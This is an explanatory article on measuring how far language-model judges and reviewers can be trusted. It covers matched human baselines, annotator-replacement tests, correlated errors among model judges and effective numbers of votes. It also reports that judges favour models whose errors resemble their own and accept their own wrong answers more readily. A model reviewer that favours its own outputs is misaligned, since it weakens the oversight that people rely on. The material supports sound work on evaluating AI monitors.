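Suppose five experts each judge reports correctly 80% of the time and make independent errors. Any two of them agree on 68% of reports (both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%), and their majority is right on 94%. An equally accurate model with independent errors would match the majority on 77% of reports. The model is no more accurate than each expert, but comparing 77% with 68% would make it look better. The right comparison is with a sixth expert of the same ability, who would also match the majority on 77%.

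He and colleagues call the usual comparison the *raw gap*:

raw gap = alpha among individual humans − alpha between the judge and the pooled label

A positive gap favours the humans. To make the comparison fairer, they replace the first term with a *held-out-human baseline*, which they compute as follows:

1. Remove one rater from the panel.
2. Take the median of the remaining raters' scores for each item.
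3. Pair the removed rater's scores with those medians.
4. Repeat this for every rater, and compute alpha over all the pairs together.

The *matched gap* is then

matched gap = alpha between held-out humans and the other raters' medians − alpha between the judge and the pooled label

He and colleagues applied both measures to three existing software benchmarks, using the judge that each original study had found best. Three people had rated each of 1,163 summaries of computer code, six had rated each of 400 commit messages (short notes describing a change to code), and nine students had rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. These are some of the results over all items, with gaps computed before rounding:

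| Task and criterion | Judge | Between humans | Judge and pooled label | Held-out human | Raw gap | Matched gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Summaries of Python code: adequate content | GPT-4-turbo | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 | +0.06 | +0.12 |
| Commit messages: what changed | GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 | +0.16 | +0.24 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | GPT-4 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
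| Code readability | Mistral Large | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 | −0.05 | +0.12 |

The raw gap favours the judges on the last two criteria, but the matched gap favours the humans on both, although the difference on readability is not statistically significant. The matched gap favours the humans by 0.03 to 0.30 in all nine combinations of task, criterion and programming language. The correction works less well on the code summaries because removing one of three raters leaves only two to pool.

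### Disputed items

An overall coefficient can hide large differences between items. On half of the commit messages, the six raters' scores for how well the message explained the change differed by two points or more on a scale from 0 to 4. Judge models often appear to do well on such disputed items. GPT-4's alpha with the pooled label was 0.63 on these messages, compared with 0.40 among the humans.

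Part of this lead comes from pooling. Against the held-out-human baseline of 0.57, GPT-4's lead falls to 0.06, which is not statistically significant. Item selection can also contribute to the lead. A message enters the disputed group when its raters give different scores, whether because it is ambiguous or because one of them chose carelessly. This selection automatically lowers measured human agreement, but it doesn't lower the judge's agreement in the same way because the judge's score plays no part in it.

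He and colleagues use two controls for this effect. The *split-panel control* needs at least six raters. Three of them determine which items count as disputed, and the other three provide the scores to compare. GPT-4's lead on the disputed messages was only 0.03 when averaged over all 20 ways of splitting the panel.

The other control, the *constant-quality null*, treats one of the human raters as if they were the model. The remaining raters determine which items are disputed, and the researchers calculate the matched gap for the removed human. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo had led the humans by 0.43 on adequacy of content, for both Java and Python. But a human in the judge's place also led, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. Scored the same way as that human, GPT-4-turbo had a smaller lead, of 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python. Its lead on disputed summaries is therefore no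 evidence that it judges them better than a person.

Selection can also make a judge look worse, because if a study picks out the items on which all raters agreed, human agreement is 1.00 by definition. He and colleagues checked this by selecting items based only on the other raters' agreement, leaving out the human being compared. That human's agreement on the unanimous commit messages then fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for what changed and to 0.76 for why. GPT-4 was still significantly worse on both. On readability, however, Mistral Large's shortfall on high-agreement items fell from 0.27 to 0.13 and was no longer significant.

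### Newer judges on the same benchmarks

He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, whose developers have since released stronger models. All three scored significantly below the held-out human on all nine overall comparisons, and they were not consistently better than the older judges. They scored lower than GPT-4 on why a commit changed the code (0.60 to 0.64, compared with 0.75) but higher on what changed (0.45 to 0.54, compared with 0.41).

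CodeVisionary and SE-Jury each combine several judgments from the small model GPT-5.4-mini. On readability, CodeVisionary's alpha was 0.52 and SE-Jury's was 0.46. Both were above the human baseline of 0.40, but not significantly. But on why a commit changed the code, SE-Jury's alpha was −0.04.

The results do not show that newer models understand code less well. The researchers reused prompts that the original studies had found best for older judges, which may have put the newer ones at a disadvantage. The criteria are also partly subjective, so a model with a different but defensible standard of conciseness would score badly. *SLR-Eval* gave its judges the narrower task of deciding whether a list contains a specific point, which probably helps explain why they matched people so closely.

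### The alternative annotator test

A matched gap shows how far a judge is from a typical human, but a team still has to decide whether the judge is good enough to use. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this into a statistical test. It needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. For labels such as pass and fail, it works like this:

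1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, compare how many of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the model with how many gave the same label as the person left out.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the model is.
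4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Because of the allowance, a model can pass even if it is slightly worse than the people it replaces. Suppose a model and an expert tie on 75 of 100 reports, the model does better on 10, and the expert does better on 15. The share of reports on which each does at least as well as the other is then 0.85 for the model and 0.90 for the expert. With an allowance of ε = 0.2, the model wins (t = −3), but with ε = 0.1 it does not (t = −1).

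Calderon and colleagues suggest setting ε to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, partly because replacing an expert saves more money. They accept any value that users can justify, including by the consequences of mistakes. A safety team should usually choose a lower value, because the harm from missing a bad report can far outweigh the savings on an expert's time. The researchers also varied ε for four models. All four passed on all but two datasets when ε was above 0.3, and all four failed on all but one when it was below 0.05.

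The study tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one way of prompting. With a plain prompt, no model passed on the expert labels for MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark. Success also varied within a single task. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

The standard test has a serious weakness when one label is rare. Suppose three experts agree that 10 of 100 reports are bad, and a model labels every report good without reading it. The model ties with each expert on 90 reports and loses on 10, so its share of wins and ties is 0.90 against the expert's 1.00. With ε = 0.2, it still beats all three experts and passes the test. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this problem and offer a version that gives each label equal total weight. In that version, the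 model's share falls to 0.50 and it fails. Anyone using the test on safety reports needs the weighted version.

The test also requires the same annotators to label many items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the model passes if the data show that the replacement increases disagreement (one minus alpha) by less than 10%. For example, if the human alpha is 0.60, alpha must stay above 0.56. The model that passes every report would fail because it would lower alpha from 1 to 0.47.

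Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. One dataset, of small photographs, has known correct labels, so the researchers could compare the test's results with actual accuracy. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. Most datasets don't allow this check, and the test cannot detect mistakes that the model shares with the humans.

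Many organizations have only one expert to compare a model with. Calderon and colleagues suggest recruiting less qualified people and testing whether they or the model come closer to the expert. The result shows who should label the remaining cases. But weak recruits make the model look good, so the team should publish who they were and how well they agreed.

### When humans barely agree

A model can also agree with humans as much as they agree with each other because the humans often disagree. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) studied whether chatbots abandon a position when a user challenges it with philosophical arguments. GPT-4o judged whether each chatbot had given way. Two people labelled the same 30 responses and agreed on 21, with a kappa of 0.395. On all 30, GPT-4o's kappa with the humans was between 0.405 and 0.469.

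Au and Noronha conclude that most of the error comes from ambiguous labels rather than a systematic failure of the judge. That is plausible, since most disagreements concerned partial concessions, but it doesn't make the judge reliable. If every response has a right label and two equally accurate people make independent errors, 70% agreement implies that each is right about 82% of the time. A model that only matches them could be wrong in nearly one case in five. In *SLR-Eval*, people agreed on 89.6% of cases, which implies an error rate of about 5% under the same assumptions. Real error rates could be higher in both studies, because people can make the same mistakes.

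The human baseline is also very uncertain, with an approximate 95% interval for kappa of 0.06 to 0.73 on 30 responses. The judge had a kappa of 0.51 with human labels on the full set of 152 responses, but only the 30 shared ones allow a direct comparison with human agreement.

The readability benchmark illustrates the same problem with more models. He and colleagues devised a score called Human-Ceiling Agreement. A score of 0 means a model is no closer to the human ratings than random scoring, and 1 means it is as close as the humans are to each other. Items on which people agree get more weight. On readability, where human alpha was only 0.23, even small models with about seven billion parameters scored between 0.61 and 0.79, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. The uncertainty intervals overlapped widely. On the content of Java summaries, where human alpha was 0.81, the judges were clearly separated,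 with CodeLlama-34B scoring 0.06 and GPT-4-turbo 0.57. Scoring close to "human level" is therefore a much weaker result on the readability benchmark.

Omar and colleagues recommend using their test only if human alpha is at least 0.2. In their simulations, a model that labelled items at random began to pass it when human agreement fell below 0.1. The threshold guards against that, but it is far too low to show that the human labels are good enough for safety decisions.

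### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Low agreement may come from careless raters or vague instructions, which a team can fix with training or a clearer rubric. But sometimes informed people reasonably disagree, and collecting more ratings will not produce a single right verdict.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that requiring one answer loses information when more than one is reasonable. They propose letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. An alternative is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both yes and no are reasonable. Suppose ten experts, forced to choose, split 5–5 on whether a report should pass. Five may be sure that it should pass and five sure that it should fail, or all ten may consider both verdicts defensible. If the experts can select both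 answers, the team can tell a real dispute from a borderline report on which either verdict from a model would be acceptable.

Agreement also needs to be checked within groups of raters. Omar and colleagues tested models on ratings of chatbot safety from people in 13 overlapping groups, defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed with raters drawn from the whole pool. Only Gemma-3-12B passed within every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. For studies that aim to preserve a range of views, the researchers also offer a stricter test that fails a model if it makes the ratings much more uniform.

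He and colleagues recommend reporting results on disputed items separately and keeping human review for them. A safety team can do this by storing each expert's verdict alongside the pooled label. If three experts pass a report and two fail it, the team should not count a model's "fail" as a plain error, because the two experts may have noticed a problem the others missed.

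## Whether two models make independent errors

A reviewer that agrees with experts as often as experts agree with each other is still wrong about some cases. A second reviewer is most useful if it gets those cases right. Two reviewers make *independent* errors if learning that one is wrong about a case does not change the probability that the other is wrong about it.

Independent errors coincide at a predictable rate, which is the product of the two error rates. In the 1,000-report example, each reviewer is wrong about 100 reports, so independent errors would coincide on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of reports, or 10. Both reviewers are actually wrong about 46. *Error correlation* puts this excess on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that the reviewers are always wrong together:

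r = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and p₁₂ is the share of cases that both reviewers get wrong. In the example, r = (0.046 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.40.

This correlation makes a second opinion less useful. The first reviewer is wrong about 10% of reports. If the errors were independent, the two reviewers would agree on 820 reports and be wrong about 10 of those, or 1.2%. With the actual counts, they agree on 892 and are wrong about 46, or 5.2%. Agreement therefore cuts the risk of error by about half, whereas with independent errors it would cut the risk by nearly 90%. The correlation also means that fewer of the first reviewer's errors lead to a disagreement.

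### Hard cases and shared flaws

Errors can coincide because some cases are harder than others. Each reviewer in the example is wrong about 40 of the 100 bad reports but only 60 of the 900 sound ones. Errors are *independent given difficulty* if they are independent among equally hard cases. If errors were independent within each of these two groups, both reviewers would be wrong about 16 bad reports and 4 sound ones, or 20 in total. The difference between bad and sound reports therefore explains 10 of the 36 extra shared errors. The other 26 must come from finer differences in difficulty or from flaws the two models share.

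*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) lists several likely sources of shared errors among judges, including shared training text, similar architectures and reused prompts. It also notes that a majority vote weighted by each judge's accuracy is the best way to combine verdicts only if the verdicts are independent given the right answer.

The cause of the overlap affects what a team can do about the 46 wrong reports. If the two models share flaws, a third model may not have them. But a report that is hard for every reviewer will also be hard for a third model.

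### Shared wrong answers among 350 models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. For each pair, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the average pair matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

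These percentages show how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They overstate how much the models' errors are related, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and two unrelated people would also tend to pick it. They also don't give the probability that both models are wrong. The measure doesn't work for pass or fail verdicts, since two wrong verdicts on the same report always match.

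Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models were associated with more matching errors. The effects below are in percentage points. The last row sums their estimates for a pair in which both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
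| Both models more accurate | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On HELM, how often two models made the same errors depended about six times as much on their accuracy as on having the same developer. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, developer and architecture together mattered more. Models from different companies sometimes made the same errors too. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

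They also tested using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Suppose a judge is wrong about 20 of 100 questions. If a weaker model gives the same wrong answer on 9 of those 20 and the right answer on 5, the judge marks 9 wrong answers as correct and 5 correct answers as wrong, so the model's score is 4 points too high. A stronger model that shared 5 of the judge's errors and answered 12 of the 20 correctly would score 7 points too low. In the real data, judges likewise inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones. A judge that reads a full answer with its reasoning, instead of only checking it against an answer key, might sometimes notice its own mistake.

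In another experiment, 20 models rated how well applicants' résumés fitted various jobs. In a simulation, each employer used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the rankings had been independent, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for any of the jobs. But employers hired the best applicants when they all used the latest models, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models. A less correlated model is therefore a poor choice of second reviewer if it is also much less accurate.

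### Error consistency and CAPA

A better measure of overlap should count shared errors and allow for the models' accuracy. *Error consistency*, which comes from research on image recognition, has the same form as kappa:

error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs is the share of cases on which both models are right or both are wrong. c_exp is the share expected from independent models with accuracies a₁ and a₂:

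c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

In the 1,000-report example, c_obs is 0.892 and c_exp is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so error consistency is 0.072 / 0.18 = 0.40. This equals the error correlation because the two reviewers are equally accurate. It is lower than their kappa of 0.49, which is based on how often they flag reports rather than how often they are right.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, identified two weaknesses in error consistency, which counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how confident the models are. Their alternative, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), changes both terms of the formula.

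For observed agreement, CAPA uses the probability that a model gives to each option. If p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the two models' probabilities for option o, then

observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

This is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. For the expected term, let q₁ and q₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. An independent model would spread the rest evenly over the wrong options, so with n options

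expected agreement = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) × average of 1 / (n − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa's chance term would not work here because multiple-choice options are in arbitrary order, so a model's overall rate of choosing "B" means nothing.

Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right and give all their probability to one answer. Both are right on 58% of questions and both are wrong on 18%. When both are wrong, they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Observed agreement is 0.58 + (0.18 × 0.6) = 0.688. Expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52, so CAPA is 0.168 / 0.48 = 0.35. Error consistency would be 0.43 because it also counts different wrong answers as agreement. With only two labels and no probabilities, as in the 1,000-report example, the two measures are identical.

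Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its own group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so the researchers concluded that difficulty was not a significant cause of the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

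The rise in CAPA could be partly due to more accurate models being more confident, because confidence alone can raise CAPA. Two identical models would have a CAPA of 0 if they gave 40% to the right option and 20% to each of three wrong ones on every question. But Goel and colleagues found the same trend with other measures, so confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Kim and colleagues' finding about accurate models also supports the trend, although half of that evidence comes from the same leaderboard. Goel and colleagues also showed that judges favour models whose errors resemble their own.

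### Nine judges and about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated errors were among models acting as judges. The nine judges came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if its answer differed from the majority's.

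The average error correlation between two judges was 0.39. To express this as a number of independent votes, Kohli used a formula from survey sampling. If k judges have errors with the same variance σ² and the same correlation r, the variance of their average error is σ²[1 + (k − 1)r] / k. For n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

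Kohli's panel has 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that above 1/r, or about 2.6. The two reviewers in the 1,000-report example have 2 / 1.40 = 1.43 effective votes, so the second adds less than half a vote.

Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI), on choices between two explanations of an event (AlphaNLI), and on answer pairs from RewardBench.

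| Task | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Majority of nine right | Best single judge right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, a simulation of nine independent judges with the same error rates reached 94%, 22 points above the real panel. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy raised the panel's score by only 0.2 points. Rewording the prompt or making the answers more random barely changed the correlation, while asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

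All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of the MNLI pairs, and they were right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong.

Kohli also checked whether difficulty could explain the overlap. He grouped the items by how much the hundred people disagreed about them, as a measure of difficulty, and shuffled each judge's errors within each group. This kept the error rates and the effect of difficulty but removed any other link between judges. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Items that people find ambiguous therefore don't explain most of the overlap, although some sentences may be hard for language models in ways that human disagreement doesn't capture.

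An average correlation can also hide how often all the judges fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found an average error correlation of 0.46. Using that average, a standard statistical model with one common cause of error predicted that all 15 language models would be wrong on 0.11% of questions. They were all wrong on 3.3%, or 16 of 480. The gap persisted with only one model per developer. Some of the 16 questions may have had faulty answer keys, which would make every good model appear wrong.

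### How far the two-vote result carries

Kohli's figures depend on treating the majority label from a hundred people as correct, and two thirds of the items were drawn from those with medium or high human disagreement. On 22 of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, fewer than half of the people had chosen the "right" label. Some shared errors may therefore be defensible readings. But the correlation was higher on RewardBench, where the answers are more clear-cut.

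The comparison with the best single judge disadvantages panels more than it appears to, because Kohli used the reference labels to identify that judge afterwards. The best judge's 6.5-point lead on SNLI is too large to be due to chance, but a user without labels could not have known which judge to pick. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI.

The correlation between models' errors also varies by task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 questions, which would make their three forecasts about as informative as 1.2 independent ones. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, based on earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because an event that nobody could foresee makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

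Developers have also replaced most of Kohli's models. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the three language tasks with 32 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Despite the much larger panel, they found only 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI. The formula gives an average correlation of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in Kohli's panel. Only 42 of the 496 pairs of models shared a developer, so shared developers cannot explain most of the difference.

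The newer models matched the human majority on MNLI 66% of the time on average, compared with 67.5% for Kohli's. They may be converging on readings that differ from the crowd's. Li and colleagues therefore also measured how closely the split in the panel's votes matched the split among the hundred people. On this measure, the 32 models did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the task.

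### A panel that beat its best member

A panel with few effective votes can still be more accurate than its best single judge. In *SynthAVE*, a study from Amazon, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used seven models from different developers to check product data. Given a product description and a claim such as "colour: silver", each model decided whether the text supported the claim, contradicted it or left it open. Each model used three different prompts, making 21 judges. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.36, so the panel had only about 2.6 effective votes. The majority vote was still right on 95.2% of 12,726 products, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

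The reference labels favour the panel. The researchers started with labels from the program that had generated the product data. They accepted a label without human review if the panel's majority agreed with it, so the majority is right by definition on those products, which were 88.9% of the total. An expert decided the labels for the rest.

An expert audit of 400 accepted labels implies that about 2.4% of all accepted labels are wrong, or 2.1% of all products. Correcting those labels would lower the panel's score to about 93.1%. The best single judge's score could go up or down, because it may have been right on some of these products and agreed with the panel on others. It would overtake the panel only if it had been right on about three quarters of them, which is unlikely because most judges were wrong on these products. The panel's lead is probably real but smaller than 3 points.

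Unanimous verdicts were also more reliable than in Kohli's study. The auditor found no errors in a sample of 100, so the true error rate could be as high as about 3%, compared with Kohli's 9%. The two panels had similar numbers of effective votes, so that number alone does not determine how reliable a unanimous verdict is. The task matters too. It is usually easier to tell whether a product description mentions a silver finish than whether one sentence implies another, and the average judge was right 88% of the time in *SynthAVE*, compared with about two thirds of the time on MNLI.

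The study also compared ways of using three judges. Three models with one prompt each were right on 91.8% of products on average, while one model with three prompts was right on 89.9%. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between different prompts to the same model and 0.34 between different models. The study reports the 0.53 as a correlation within a "family", but each family contained only one model, so there is no data on two different models from the same developer.

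### Choosing the members of a panel

Li and colleagues tested whether the most accurate models make the best panel. They tried every panel of five and of seven judges on the three language tasks and on a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. In all eight combinations of task and panel size, some other panel was both more accurate and more diverse in its errors than the panel of top individual judges.

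Replacing just one or two members improved both. When the researchers chose the replacements for accuracy, the panel gained 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. The largest gain was on SNLI, where replacing Qwen3.8-max and Gemini 3.6 Flash with GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6-terra raised a seven-member panel's accuracy from 85.9% to 88.6%. GPT-5.6-terra ranked only 29th of 32 on its own. Such swaps work because a strong model adds little to the vote if it makes the same errors as the other members.

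But Li and colleagues chose and tested the panels on the same items. Picking the best of several thousand candidates this way favours panels that happened to do well on those items, so the gains on new items would probably be smaller. When they chose replacements mainly for diversity, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. In a later check on the full language datasets, with six of the 32 models replaced, the same rule raised accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.26 points.

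Requiring models to come from different developers barely increased a panel's diversity. Li and colleagues compared random panels of nine with panels that had at most one model per developer. The one-per-developer panels were as diverse as the random ones on MNLI and about 2% more diverse on the other two tasks. A random panel of nine already includes models from several developers, so this comparison is little evidence about panels drawn entirely from one. But it suggests that a one-per-developer rule is a weak way to choose members.

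### How much a different developer adds

We can apply the correlations from these studies to the 1,000-report example. If each reviewer is wrong about 100 reports and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong about 10 + 90r of the reports. The rows from Kohli use the MNLI results.

| Pair of reviewers | r | Effective votes | Reports both get wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent errors | 0 | 2.00 | 10 |
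| Kohli: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout | 0.16 | 1.72 | 24 |
| *SynthAVE*: different developers | 0.34 | 1.49 | 41 |
| Kohli: different developers | 0.39 | 1.44 | 45 |
| Kohli: two models from one developer | 0.44 | 1.39 | 49 |
| *SynthAVE*: one model, different prompts | 0.53 | 1.31 | 58 |
| Kohli: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 | 1.25 | 64 |

Using another developer's model is clearly better than asking the same model again with a new prompt. In *SynthAVE*, this would reduce the shared errors from 58 to 41. Two other studies support this. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured how many of the distinct findings in two written reviews appeared in both. The share was 52% to 62% for two sessions of the same model and 37% to 46% for different models, though part of the difference could arise because some models report more findings than others. In *Verification Mirage*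 (2026), models checked answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than another model's, even after the researchers allowed for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were.

The advantage of a model from another developer over a different model from the same developer is much smaller, with 45 shared errors instead of 49. This estimate is rough because Kohli had only two same-developer pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta. The difference in correlation was larger on RewardBench, at 0.11 instead of 0.05, which would mean about 10 fewer shared errors. Kim and colleagues also estimated that sharing a developer had a modest effect.

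Which two models are paired matters more than whether they come from different developers. The least and most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel both combined models from different developers, but the least correlated pair would share 24 errors and the most correlated 64. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout were each wrong about a third of the time, so their low correlation does not reflect a gap in accuracy. A team should therefore measure the error correlation of several candidate pairs on its own labelled reports. Kohli's estimate of effective votes settled after 200 to 300 items, with judges that were wrong about a third of the time. If reviewers are wrong on about 10% of reports, the team would need roughly three times as many labelled reports to observe the same number of errors.

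## Which errors a disagreement can reveal

A team that escalates only disagreements never sends a human the reports that both reviewers get wrong. The value of the check therefore depends on how many reports both reviewers get right, how many only one gets wrong, and how many both get wrong. In the 1,000-report example, these counts are 846, 108 and 46.

If only two verdicts are possible, two reviewers who are both wrong must give the same verdict, because there is only one wrong verdict to give. Such a case is a *false agreement*. Call a case faulty if at least one reviewer gets it wrong. Comparing verdicts can then reveal at most

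share of faulty cases revealed = one wrong / (one wrong + both wrong)

In the example, this is 108 / 154, or 70%. The second reviewer disagrees on 54 of the first reviewer's 100 errors, but on only 18 of the 40 most serious ones, where the first reviewer passes a bad report.

Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, state this bound and show how much it can vary between systems of similar accuracy. They studied a program that classifies photographs of skin lesions as cancer or not. One part retrieves similar photographs and takes their majority diagnosis, and the other, a vision-language model, gives the final answer. The researchers added misleading text to the images, such as a statement that the lesion was benign. When the retrieval step used the whole photograph, the text was too small for it to read, and the two parts disagreed on 57% of faulty cases. When the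 program cropped the photograph to the lesion first, the text misled both parts more often, and they disagreed on only 29%. Both versions were about 77% accurate on unaltered images.

The bound applies only to comparisons of two-way verdicts. With more options, two wrong answers can differ, as they often did in Kim and colleagues' study. A rubric or a confidence score can also reveal a difference between two reviewers who both pass a bad report.

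### Why a better check can show lower agreement

If the two reviewers in the example were just as accurate on both bad and sound reports, but their errors were independent given the experts' decision, they would share 20 errors instead of 46.

| | Pair in the example | Pair with independent errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both right | 846 | 820 |
| One wrong (disagreement) | 108 | 160 |
| Both wrong (false agreement) | 46 | 20 |
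| Raw agreement | 89% | 84% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Faulty cases revealed | 70% | 89% |
| First reviewer's 100 errors revealed | 54 | 80 |

The pair with independent errors is the better check, although its raw agreement is lower and its kappa is half as high. If a human correctly settled every disagreement, 20 reports would still have the wrong verdict, compared with 46 for the pair in the example.

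The reason is a simple identity for two-way verdicts:

disagreements = first reviewer's errors + second reviewer's errors − 2 × false agreements

If the error counts stay fixed, every additional false agreement removes two disagreements. Two reviewers who each misjudge 100 of 1,000 reports could agree on between 80% and 100% of the reports. At 100%, they would make the same 100 mistakes, and the second reviewer would reveal none of the first one's. The identity also allows a team to estimate false agreements from a labelled sample and a count of disagreements. In the example, 108 disagreements imply (100 + 100 − 108) / 2 = 46 false agreements.

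Low agreement is a good sign only if both reviewers are accurate. A second reviewer that decided by coin toss would disagree with the first on about 500 reports and reveal about 50 of the first reviewer's errors, nearly as many as in the example. But the human would also have to read about 450 reports that the first reviewer had judged correctly.

### How often agreed verdicts are wrong

The risk of false agreement also depends on which verdict the reviewers agree on. In the example, both reviewers pass 826 reports, of which 22 (2.7%) are bad, and both flag 66, of which 24 (36%) are sound. The overall figure of 5.2% is too high for the reports both pass and far too low for those both flag.

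Gun's study of debt limits in company filings found the reverse pattern. Gun had models from Anthropic and OpenAI read a sample of filings in full. These models found a limit in 138 of the 140 filings where all four original systems had flagged one, and in 16 of the 220 where none had. Gun estimates that about 5% of the unanimous negatives were wrong, or about 1% under a narrower definition of a limit. A likely reason for the difference is that a positive verdict rests on a passage the system has found, while a unanimous negative may mean that all four systems overlooked the same passage. The models used for checking may have missed some of the same limits, since they were language models too.

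Model judges tend to disagree on cases that people also find hard. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) had two model judges and human annotators mark answers to riddles from different communities. The humans disagreed on 27% of the answers on which the models disagreed, 8.4 times the rate for answers on which the models agreed. But the judges individually also rejected 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one. If two judges are both too strict in this way, comparing their verdicts will not reveal it.

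Systematic reviews, which combine the results of all the studies on a question, offer a practical test of paired models. Two people normally extract the data from each study independently and then resolve their differences. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract 48 items from each of eight studies of repeat knee surgery in young patients, 384 items in total. Compared with a human reference, both models were fully correct on 315 items, both partially correct on 28 and both incorrect on 15. The models received different grades on the other 26.

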